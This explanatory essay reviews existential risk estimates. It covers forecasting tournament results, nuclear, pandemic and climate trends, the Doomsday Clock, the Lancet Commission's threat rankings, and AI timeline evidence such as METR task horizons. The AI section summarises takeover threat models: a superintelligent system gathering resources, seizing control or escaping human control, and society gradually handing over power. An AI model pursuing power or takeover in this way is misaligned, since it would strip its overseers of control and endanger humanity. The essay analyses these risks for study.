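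Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) gives the scores.

Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did worse. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across this and three tests of language models, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

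Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. So the forecasters expected too much of new technology in one field and too little in another, rather than consistently underestimating it.

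Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed nothing would change or current trends would continue. Those rules are hard to beat when most questions are about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a reason to prefer a group's median to any single person's estimate, including Ord's.

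Forecasters' accuracy on these short-range questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-run danger, including extinction, which is the most important result for existential risk. FRI had hoped to use short-range accuracy to identify whose long-range views deserve more trust, but so far it can't.

The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to raise their estimate of the risk from AI, perhaps to a few times its current level. Their own conditional forecasts give this some support, since they more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI when they assumed that transformative AI or AGI would arrive by 2070. FRI's 2026 panel likewise thought rapid progress made a catastrophe by 2100 about five times as likely. But the superforecasters' mistakes don't show that the experts' figure is correct, because a forecaster could be wrong about AI solving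 olympiad problems and still be right that it is very unlikely to kill everyone.

### Should governments use these numbers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. Their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, compares these estimates with the probabilities officials normally rely on. Insurers can predict car accidents from millions of earlier ones, but extinction by AI has no similar class of past events. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from well-tested physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI might destroy humanity. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think numbers based only on judgement are just feelings expressed as numbers.

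Narayanan and Kapoor add that we cannot measure anyone's skill at forecasting events this rare, so a record of accuracy on elections or wars doesn't show that a forecaster can predict them. They also argue that in a democracy, officials who restrict what people may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owe those people reasons they could reasonably be expected to accept. A panel's median estimate of 5% doesn't meet that standard if the panel cannot explain how it arrived at the number. They prefer policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones.

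The tournament's results support much of this. Wording changed estimates by a factor of a million, months of argument produced almost no convergence, and accuracy was unrelated to long-run beliefs. We would expect these results if the estimates had little solid evidence behind them.

The usual reply is that governments cannot avoid assuming a probability, because every decision implies one. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills all 8 billion people alive. If a government values each life at $1 million, the safeguard is worth buying if the risk is above one in 80,000. A government that knows all this and refuses is acting as if the risk were lower, and nobody can check that estimate unless the government states it.

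Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that the "tenth" is as much a guess as the risk itself, and that a government may refuse for reasons unrelated to expected deaths. The reply to them shows that choices commit people to rough limits on their estimates of the risk, but it doesn't make those estimates more accurate.

But rough limits on the probability are sometimes enough to make a decision. The superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, or about one in 260, and the experts at 3%. Even Fodor's estimate is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Any of these estimates would justify the $10 billion safeguard under the other assumptions, so the government could decide without settling which is right. If the safeguard cost $10 trillion, the threshold would be one in 80, or 1.25%. The experts' estimate would still justify the spending but the superforecasters' would not, and nobody knows how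 to resolve that disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning is most persuasive for such expensive policies, although doing nothing would also be a gamble on who is right.

Clancy asked whether faster science is worth the danger of engineered pandemics. If the worst pandemics stopped short of ending civilisation, the benefits of science would outweigh the new dangers as long as these added less than about 0.15% a year to mortality. The tournament's experts and superforecasters both gave forecasts well below that, so their disagreement didn't affect the result. If pandemics could end civilisation, the experts' higher figures could reverse the result, depending on how much one values the long-run future. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but their scores so far are no better than the experts'.

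## Are the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change rising or falling?

In his 2024 reassessment of *The Precipice*, Ord concluded that the existential risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote the book, while the risk from nuclear war had risen. For pandemics he saw many changes but no clear overall direction. He gave no new figures, because he had rounded most of the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and none of the risks had moved that far.

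Ord calls a change in the danger itself "causal" and a change in what people know about it "evidential". Both have happened at once with climate change.

### Climate change: fewer extreme futures

The damage from climate change depends on how much carbon humanity emits, how much warming that carbon causes, and how much harm the warming does. Ord had important updates on emissions and warming.

Climate scientists have often described future emissions using four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), numbered by the strength of the greenhouse effect in 2100. Many of the most dire predictions assume the highest path, RCP 8.5. Ord says the world is now clearly not on that path, and that emissions are heading somewhere between the lowest two. Many people had hoped for faster cuts, but much of the existential risk comes from the worst cases, so even a move to the middle of the range reduces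 it.

The standard measure of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide is equilibrium climate sensitivity, roughly the warming that would follow if carbon dioxide doubled from its pre-industrial level. It would be about 1.2°C if nothing else changed, but water vapour and clouds also respond to warming, which makes the sensitivity higher and much harder to estimate. When Ord wrote his book, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) put the likely range at 1.5–4.5°C, which had hardly changed in 40 years. "Likely" meant a two-thirds chance, which left about a one in six chance that the sensitivity was above 4.5°C. The IPCC has since narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C and is 95% confident that the sensitivity is below 5°C.

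These updates reinforce each other, because the most extreme warming requires both high emissions and a sensitive climate. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of very high emissions has fallen from 20% to 2%, and the chance of a climate sensitivity above 4.5°C from 17% to 10%. If the two are independent, the chance of both has fallen from 3.4% to 0.2%.

Ord considers the fall in expected emissions causal, since efforts to limit climate change have kept emissions below what they would have been. The narrower range for sensitivity is purely evidential. Some of the fall in expected emissions may be evidential too. Ord calls the four paths somewhat arbitrary, and if RCP 8.5 was never likely, part of the fall corrects an earlier overestimate.

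The IPCC's central estimates for warming by the end of the century are about 1.8°C and 2.7°C above pre-industrial levels for its nearest equivalents to the lowest two paths, and 4.4°C for the successor to RCP 8.5. Ord's judgement about emissions therefore implies roughly 2–3°C of warming, with some chance of considerably more if the climate is more sensitive than the IPCC estimates.

Climate change is still getting worse, because the planet will keep warming as long as humanity adds carbon dioxide to the air. But the chance of extreme warming has fallen, and the existential risk has probably fallen with it. Ord reported no similar progress on the question of how likely extreme warming would be to cause an existential catastrophe.

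### Nuclear war: the chance of war and the size of the arsenals

When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, he thought war between great powers within the decade was almost unthinkable. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 brought them closer to war than he had expected. Some people called for a no-fly zone over Ukraine, which could have immediately led American and Russian forces to shoot at each other. By 2024, Ord thought the tension had eased from its peak and had never reached the level of the Cuban Missile Crisis, but that the situation was still much worse than anyone had anticipated when he was writing the book.

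He also expected a new arms race. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, had nearly lapsed in 2021 and could not be renewed again. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of all funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had withdrawn from the field.

New START expired in February 2026. It was the last international agreement limiting the number of nuclear weapons, according to the German broadcaster DW. Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear forces for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), told DW that nuclear states were sidelining their commitments to disarm and "flexing their nuclear muscles".

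The world's total number of nuclear warheads has fallen since the Cold War as the United States and Russia have dismantled old ones, but the number available for use appears to have grown slightly in the past year. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that nine countries had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use, and most of the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. The stockpiles held about 130 more warheads (1.4%) than a year earlier, though part of this increase could reflect better information, since both years' figures are estimates.

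Al Jazeera's *Nuclear risks rise as powers expand and modernise arsenals* reports that SIPRI expects the number of nuclear warheads worldwide to start rising in the coming years, as dismantling slows and countries deploy new weapons faster. China's arsenal is growing fastest, from about 600 warheads to 620 in a year, but the United States and Russia still own nearly 86% of the world's warheads.

How countries keep their warheads may matter as much as how many they have. According to SIPRI, about 4,012 warheads were deployed with missiles and aircraft in January 2026. The Wire, an Indian news site, puts 2,100–2,200 of these on high alert. It also reports SIPRI's finding that India and China may now occasionally keep a small number of warheads mounted on missiles in peacetime, 12 in India's case. A country that stores its warheads separately has to mount them before it can fire, which gives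 its leaders time to discover that an alarm was false. Keeping warheads mounted removes that delay, even when there are too few of them to much affect the size of the world's arsenal.

Two nuclear-armed countries, India and Pakistan, also exchanged missile, drone and air strikes for four days in May 2025. This is probably a more worrying sign than the extra warheads, because in estimates like Martin Hellman's, nuclear war is the end of a sequence that starts with a crisis. However, nobody knows how close the fighting came to nuclear use, as with the near misses of the Cold War. SIPRI thinks the risks of miscalculation and escalation are rising, according to Defence Industry Europe.

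This is reasonable evidence that a nuclear war has become more likely. There is less evidence that such a war would now be more likely to cause an existential catastrophe. Ord put the existential risk as low as one in 1,000 partly because he knew of no scientifically established way for a war with existing arsenals to cause extinction, and no convincing account of how it could permanently end civilisation. A much larger arms race could change that, but an increase of 130 warheads doesn't. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986, nearly six times as many as now.

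The existential risk from nuclear war can rise even if arsenals stay the same. David Gross's estimate suggests that the chance of nuclear war has doubled since the 1990s. If the chance of a full-scale war doubled too, Ord's estimate of the existential risk would rise from one in 1,000 to one in 500.

### Pandemics: easier attacks and better defences

Another natural pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 is likely within a lifetime. *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050* cites an estimate of 2–3% a year for one at least that large. The estimate comes from extreme value theory, a way to infer from the largest events on record how often even larger ones will happen. Joi (2024), in *Halving premature deaths by 2050 is within reach, says Lancet study*, reports a 23% chance within ten years and a 48% chance within 25. Both figures correspond to a constant risk of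 2.6% a year, so they indicate how high the risk is but not whether it is rising or falling.

At that rate we should expect two or three such pandemics a century. Ord puts the existential risk from natural pandemics at one in 10,000 over a century, or about one in 26,000 for each pandemic of this size. Even if these pandemics became twice as frequent, the existential risk from natural disease would still be very small.

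Ord puts the risk from engineered pathogens much higher, at one in 30. He is especially worried about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make an existing pathogen deadlier or more transmissible. Pathogens have escaped from laboratories more often than most people realise, and in 2024 Ord thought credible investigations were about evenly split on whether the COVID-19 virus had escaped from one. He was surprised that so few people seemed to care and that the research was continuing much as before.

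Biotechnology is also becoming available to more people, as those with less skill and simpler laboratories can copy new techniques soon after they are developed. Very few people would want to start a pandemic, but the chance that at least one of them can do so grows with the number of people who have the ability. If 10,000 people could make and release a pandemic virus, and each had a one in ten million chance of doing so in a given year, the yearly risk would be 0.1%. If a million people could, and each was just as likely to do it, the risk would be almost 10%.

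Ord thinks language models make it easier to learn how to engineer and release a pathogen, and that they will increase the risk of bioterrorism unless developers remove their ability to help with this. The size of the effect depends on how much a model adds to what a novice could learn without it. Researchers can measure this by giving one group a model and another only the internet, then comparing what the groups achieve. But they can only safely test harmless tasks or written plans. An attacker would also need to obtain materials, avoid detection and spread the pathogen, so someone who does well in such a test may still be unable to start a pandemic. A trial that finds no benefit isn't very reassuring either, because newer models may be more capable.

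AI speeds up legitimate biology as well. When Ord wrote his book, biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted 200 million. This doesn't directly create an existential risk, but Ord worries that if biology as a whole accelerates, new dangers will arrive faster and leave less time to prepare.

Defences have improved too. Vaccines had typically taken decades to develop, and experts expected a COVID-19 vaccine to take at least a couple of years, but several were ready within one. Metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the DNA and RNA in a sample and compares it with known organisms, could identify a new virus even if nobody was looking for it. Laboratories could use it to monitor waste water or the air in airports, where a new genetic sequence that kept becoming exponentially more common would be a warning before anyone had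 symptoms.

Ord is also enthusiastic about cleaner indoor air. Surprisingly little transmission happened on planes during the pandemic, partly because of their filters. Offices and schools could install similar systems, or use germicidal ultraviolet light, some forms of which may kill germs without harming skin or eyes. If each infected person infects three others, one case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection, but only about 58 if clean air halves transmission. The outbreak still grows, but slowly enough to leave much more time to make a vaccine.

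These technologies work against both natural and engineered pathogens, and they don't require the public to change its behaviour much. Research on them doesn't help attackers, which is unusual in biology. But they reduce the risk only if people install them. Biosecurity experts had expected governments to spend heavily after COVID-19 and then lose interest. According to Ord, spending on defences was disappointingly weak from the start in Britain, and worse in the United States. UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity* reports that both countries have since announced large cuts to international health aid. Such cuts could make it harder to detect an outbreak early in a poor country.

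Ord's verdict of "mixed" therefore still seems right for pandemics as a whole. I expect the risk from engineered pandemics is rising, because more people are gaining dangerous abilities while many of the defences remain unbuilt. The forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also expected the yearly risk from engineered pandemics to be higher after 2030 than before.

### What the Doomsday Clock measures

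The Doomsday Clock is the best-known indicator of whether the world is becoming more dangerous. Midnight on the clock stands for a human-made global catastrophe. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by veterans of the project that built the first atomic bomb, introduced it on a cover in June 1947. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board now reviews the clock each January. Its members choose a time after discussing how close they think humanity is to the end of civilisation, given nuclear weapons, climate change, biology and new technologies.

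| Year | Time to midnight | Main reason for the setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | Starting position |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | First hydrogen bomb tests |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| 1984 | 3 minutes | New missiles in Europe and the war in Afghanistan |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War and a major arms treaty |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korea's nuclear test and climate change |
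| 2018 | 2 minutes | Nuclear tensions and climate change |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | Mainly Russia's invasion of Ukraine |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | A "failure of leadership" |

The Bulletin has moved the hands of the Doomsday Clock 27 times, 19 of them towards midnight, and they are now closer than ever. But a minute on the Clock has no defined meaning. The time left fell from 1,020 seconds in 1991 to 85 in 2026. If the danger is inversely proportional to the time left, it is now 12 times as high as in 1991. If it depends on how far the hands have moved around a 12-hour dial, they have only gone from 97.6% of the way to 99.8%. The Bulletin doesn't say which reading is correct, or whether either is. The journalist Alex Barasch criticised it for not explaining its method or trying to quantify it.

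The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that the Clock was further from midnight in 1962, the year of the Cuban Missile Crisis (seven minutes), than in the far calmer 2007 (five minutes). But Eugene Rabinowitch, one of the Bulletin's founders, wrote that the Clock was meant to show basic changes in the continuous danger of the nuclear age, not the ups and downs of international politics. It was meant to track a state risk, which a 13-day crisis might not change. That makes it harder to justify moving the hands in 2023 because of a particular war, unless the war also increased the long-run danger.

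In its first decades, the Clock was mainly about nuclear weapons. The Bulletin added climate change in 2007 and has since cited disinformation, synthetic biology and AI. A setting from 1984 therefore isn't directly comparable with one from 2026, because adding a danger can move the hands closer to midnight even if the others haven't changed. Anders Sandberg has complained that such a "grab bag of threats" can leave people feeling unable to act on any of them.

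*Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War*, a joint editorial by Abbasi, Ali and colleagues (2023), mentions the Doomsday Clock's move to 90 seconds to midnight as a reflection of the growing risk of nuclear war. This is a reasonable report of what the board believes, but the Clock is not additional evidence beyond the invasion of Ukraine and the collapsing treaties, because the board was reacting to those events. Midnight also stands for a global catastrophe, which need not be existential, so the Clock would be of little use for measuring existential risk even if it had a scale.

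### The Lancet Commission's two extinction threats

In October 2026, the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a panel of 35 experts and public figures, named 17 major threats to human health. It said only two of them had "extinction potential" this century: nuclear conflict, including the famine that could follow, and malicious use of AI, including to make biological weapons.

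The Commission mostly used a standard public health measure, the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), which is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* explains that the Commission compared a plausible best future with a plausible worst one for each threat, and added up the difference in expected DALYs from 2025 to 2100. The Commission treated that difference as the loss policy could prevent. Fifteen threats qualified as major catastrophes because their totals exceeded one billion DALYs, about the loss from two COVID-19 pandemics.

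By this measure, obesity has the largest total, at 23.1 billion DALYs (Dockrill, 2026, *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*). CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* gives 10.4 billion for malicious AI. Obesity does not threaten humanity's survival, but it is nearly certain to harm enormous numbers of people. The measure stops in 2100, so it leaves out the later generations who would never live if humanity died out. Those generations are the main reason many philosophers treat extinction as a special kind of disaster.

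The Commission's climate figure, 1.89 billion DALYs, is the difference in health losses between about 1.8°C of warming and 4.4°C. The higher temperature matches the IPCC's estimate for the successor to RCP 8.5, the emissions path that Ord thinks the world is no longer following. If he is right, the remaining potential loss is probably smaller than the Commission's figure.

The Commission could not model extinction in the same way, because there is no record to model. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the Commission relied on expert opinion and on forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its figures for extinction caused by AI by 2100 are the tournament's medians, 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from experts. The Commission's warning about AI therefore doesn't independently confirm those forecasts or show that the risk has risen since 2022. CNN notes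 that the Commission's report acknowledges "wide divergence" among forecasters.

The label "malicious use" also describes only part of the danger it is applied to. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes a passage in which the Commission includes loss of control over an unaligned AI system, which could happen without anyone intending it. The tournament's question was about extinction caused by AI, so neither 0.4% nor 3% is an estimate for malicious use alone.

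The Commission counted 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. That is about one close call every three years, which supports its statement that the danger of nuclear war is not hypothetical. But the count doesn't cover later years, so it can't be used to tell whether close calls have become more common since. It is also evidence only about how a war might start. Whether a war could cause extinction depends on what happens to the survivors of a nuclear famine, and on that point Ord was more sceptical than the Commission.

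Natalia Kanem, who co-chairs the Commission, described both threats as carrying a "non-zero risk of human extinction". Taken literally, that is a very weak claim, since asteroids and supervolcanoes also carry a non-zero risk. The Commission left those out because they were so unlikely to matter before 2100. It also left out mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life, because nobody has made any and it is too early to quantify the danger. That omission does not mean the Commission judged the risk to be low.

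When the Commission began work in December 2022, the list of threats published for it included pandemics, climate change and conflict, but not AI (IHME, 2022). IHME is the health research institute directed by the Commission's other co-chair, Christopher Murray. AI's later ranking as one of the two gravest threats certainly shows a change in what health experts worry about. Some of that change must be a response to more capable AI systems, which would be causal in Ord's sense, but we can't tell how much from the Commission's figures.

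### Which trends are measured and which are judged

Researchers can measure many of the conditions that affect the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, but they can't measure the existential risks directly. Estimating each one still relies on judgement at some of the most important steps.

| Danger | What researchers can measure or count | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Emissions and temperature | Future policy, and whether extreme warming could end civilisation for good |
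| Nuclear war | Treaties in force and, approximately, warheads | The chance that a crisis becomes a war, and that survivors never recover |
| Natural pandemics | Past outbreaks and deaths | The chance of one far worse than any on record |
| Engineered pandemics | The cost of biological tools, vaccine development times and novices' results in trials | Who would attack, whether they would succeed, and how well defences would hold |

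The best-measured trends also have little effect on the total risk. In Ord's figures, doubling the existential risk from nuclear war would raise the total over the century by less than 0.1 percentage points, and eliminating the risk from climate change would lower it by about the same amount. Increasing the risk from engineered pandemics by just a tenth would raise the total by almost 0.3 points. So someone who accepted Ord's figures could be certain that climate risk was down and nuclear risk was up, and still not know whether humanity was safer overall. That depends mostly on engineered pandemics and AI, and Ord saw no clear trend in the risk from either.

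## How large is the risk from advanced AI now, and how soon might it peak?

AI makes up more than half of Toby Ord's estimate of existential risk over the next hundred years, and about half of experts' estimate of extinction risk in the 2022 forecasting tournament. Most of that danger would come from systems more capable than any in use now, so today's risk depends heavily on how soon someone might build them. Since October 2026, researchers have published new evidence about when that might happen, and some forecasters now expect it sooner as a result.

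### Why the risk would come as a spike

The usual argument for this risk is about superintelligent AI, meaning AI much smarter than the best humans in nearly every field. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) presents the argument, partly following Bostrom. Intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, and only a small share of the goals a machine could have would be good for people. Whatever its goal, a capable system would usually have a reason to gather resources, because they help with almost anything. Making a system safe takes work beyond making it function, so in a race between developers an unsafe system may be finished first.

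None of these steps is certain. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that whether a system seeks power depends on its objective and the constraints around it. They also describe dangers that don't require the system to seek power. People could misuse a system that works as its makers intended, or companies could rush unsafe systems into use to keep up with competitors. Society could also gradually hand over important decisions until it had no realistic way to take them back.

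McAleese treats superintelligence as a transition risk because, soon after the first such system appeared, either the catastrophe would have happened or a safe system could prevent later ones. This reasoning doesn't apply to a gradual handover of power or to misuse, which remains possible as long as people have dangerous systems. But Ord's estimate for AI mainly concerns a system that seizes control, and the date such a system arrives matters a great deal for that danger.

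### Multiplying the chance of arrival by the danger

Let a "dangerous system" be the first AI capable enough to cause an existential catastrophe. The risk it adds in a given year is roughly

chance that it arrives that year × chance that it then leads to catastrophe.

If a dangerous system has a 50% chance of arriving within some period, and a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe if it arrives, the total risk is 5%. The table shows how the yearly risk changes with the length of the period if the chance of arrival stays the same.

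| Possible arrival dates | Chance of arrival per year | Added risk per year | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 only | 50% | 5 percentage points | 5% |
| 2027–2036 | 5% | 0.5 points | 5% |
| 2027–2066 | 1.25% | 0.125 points | 5% |

The risk for 2027 is 40 times higher in the first row than in the last, although the total is the same. So two people can agree about how dangerous superintelligence is and still disagree widely about the risk next year.

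The table shows the risks as seen from today. If the second row is right and humanity reaches 2036 without a dangerous system, the chance that one arrives that year is 5 in 55, or 9%, and the risk for the year is 0.9%, nearly twice the figure in the table. Nine years without one would also be a reason to suspect that the true date is later than 2036, but would not show that the danger had passed.

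The second factor may also depend on the date. McAleese guessed in 2022 that a superintelligent system built immediately would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. By those guesses, the risk would be 45% for a system that arrived in 2027 and 15% for one that arrived in 2057. Early arrival would then raise the total risk as well as its peak. McAleese calls both numbers very uncertain, and the second depends on safety research making steady progress.

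### Task horizons and their ceiling

The best-known measure of progress towards such systems is the 50% time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI model, and estimates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person an hour. Most of the tasks are in software and similar fields, so a one-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can do half of everything people do in an hour.

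METR originally found that horizons doubled every seven months, or increased about threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's data from early 2026, puts the more recent pace at about tenfold a year. By May, the best models were too capable for the tasks to measure well. METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, so a model with a much longer horizon would have been hard to distinguish from one just above that limit.

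*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's results on a new set of tasks, including much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about one working week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months. If horizons kept doubling at that rate from 40 hours in September 2026, they would reach 2,000 hours, or a working year, around May 2028. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, they would reach it around the end of 2029.

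The horizons are more uncertain than their doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for errors in the human times. A systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 moves any forecast date by about four months. The trend itself could be wrong if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

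A bigger doubt is whether the trend applies to work that nobody can mark automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in coding and mathematics and much harder when the task is to choose a research direction.

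OpenAI's figures for its own research also show much shorter horizons. The Russian technology site iXBT reports them in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) complete 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The 50% horizon on this work would therefore be around three hours or less, under a tenth of the working-week horizon on METR's tasks. The agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, but in only 29% when building environments to train and test models.

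If real work only lags behind the tests, this gap isn't very reassuring, because a tenfold difference is 3.3 doublings, or about a year at the current pace. The writer Ramez Naam, however, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing. He found that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

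OpenAI's other figures suggest that the agents have made more progress. In March, they completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and they now complete a larger share of tasks twice as long. The task length they can manage at a 23% success rate has therefore more than doubled in about seven months, though it would have nearly quadrupled on METR's trend. OpenAI warns that its staff may also have changed which tasks they give to agents, so neither calculation establishes how fast real-world ability is growing.

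### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Another way to follow progress is to combine many tests into one score, as the research institute Epoch AI does in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI uses an internal version of the index and estimates a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Neither figure is evidence of a sudden break in the trend.

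METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses data on unreleased models provided by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, progress over the past year was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

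METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the processing power used to train models) did not cause the current acceleration. It guesses that about 80% of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes this to mean that AI is multiplying Anthropic's pace by about 1.7.

There are several reasons to be cautious about METR's estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion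 properly. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts this in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but says publishing the details could have helped other companies speed up.

Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. To say that progress has doubled, we need a scale on which each point stands for the same amount of improvement, like the degrees on a thermometer, and nobody has one for AI. If points near the top of the index have become easier to gain, the curve will bend upwards even though underlying progress is steady. If they have become harder to gain, the curve will hide an acceleration.

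Staff estimates are even weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these answers little weight because people answered quickly and faster individuals don't necessarily make a faster company. For example, if coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes that half 12 times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

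METR's findings are good evidence of acceleration, but they don't show that it can sustain itself. If AI permanently doubles the pace of research, ten years of progress takes five. But in a self-sustaining acceleration, each improvement in AI would speed up research enough to bring the next one even sooner, without more people or chips. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, and OpenAI's staff say humans came up with most of the key ideas behind its latest models. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation and isn't confident it found them all.

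### Forecast dates and what they are dates for

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 without a substantial deliberate slowdown. The other groups in the table gave later dates, but for different events.

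| Who and when | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, November 2026 | AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers with no AI | Probably 2027 |
| Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | One system that passes several tests, including a robotic one | Median October 2032 |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | AI able to fully automate over 90% of the jobs of 2025 | Median 2033 |
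| Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| FRI experts, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines able to do every occupation | 50% chance by 2116 |

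Metaculus is a forecasting website that anyone can join. The last two rows come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in which the research group AI Impacts asked different researchers different versions of the question.

FRI's experts gave their dates on the assumption that AGI arrives this century. Their median estimate was an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of their panel would agree AGI exists. Half of that chance falls before their median date of 2050, which implies about a 40% chance by then, so their median without that assumption is later than the one in the table.

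Not everyone who broadly agrees about the evidence accepts 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but says he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. He also reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. Christiano's forecast is about a catastrophe itself, while Mowshowitz's is about a level of ability that might lead to one.

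### Why some people expect 2030 and others 2050

Part of the gap comes from differing definitions. A company could automate AI research years before anyone built robots that could replace builders and barbers, and one of the safety leaders said their date would be one to three years earlier if it covered only computer jobs. In the 2023 survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks produced a date 69 years later, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Such a large difference suggests many respondents had no settled view.

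The largest substantive disagreement is over whether AI will keep speeding up AI research. Suppose AGI needs another 20 years of progress at the historical pace. If research doesn't speed up, AGI arrives around 2046. If research runs at twice that pace from now on, it arrives around 2036. If the pace starts at double and doubles again every two years, it arrives in early 2031. Forecasters who agree on how much progress is still needed could therefore differ by 15 years on the date.

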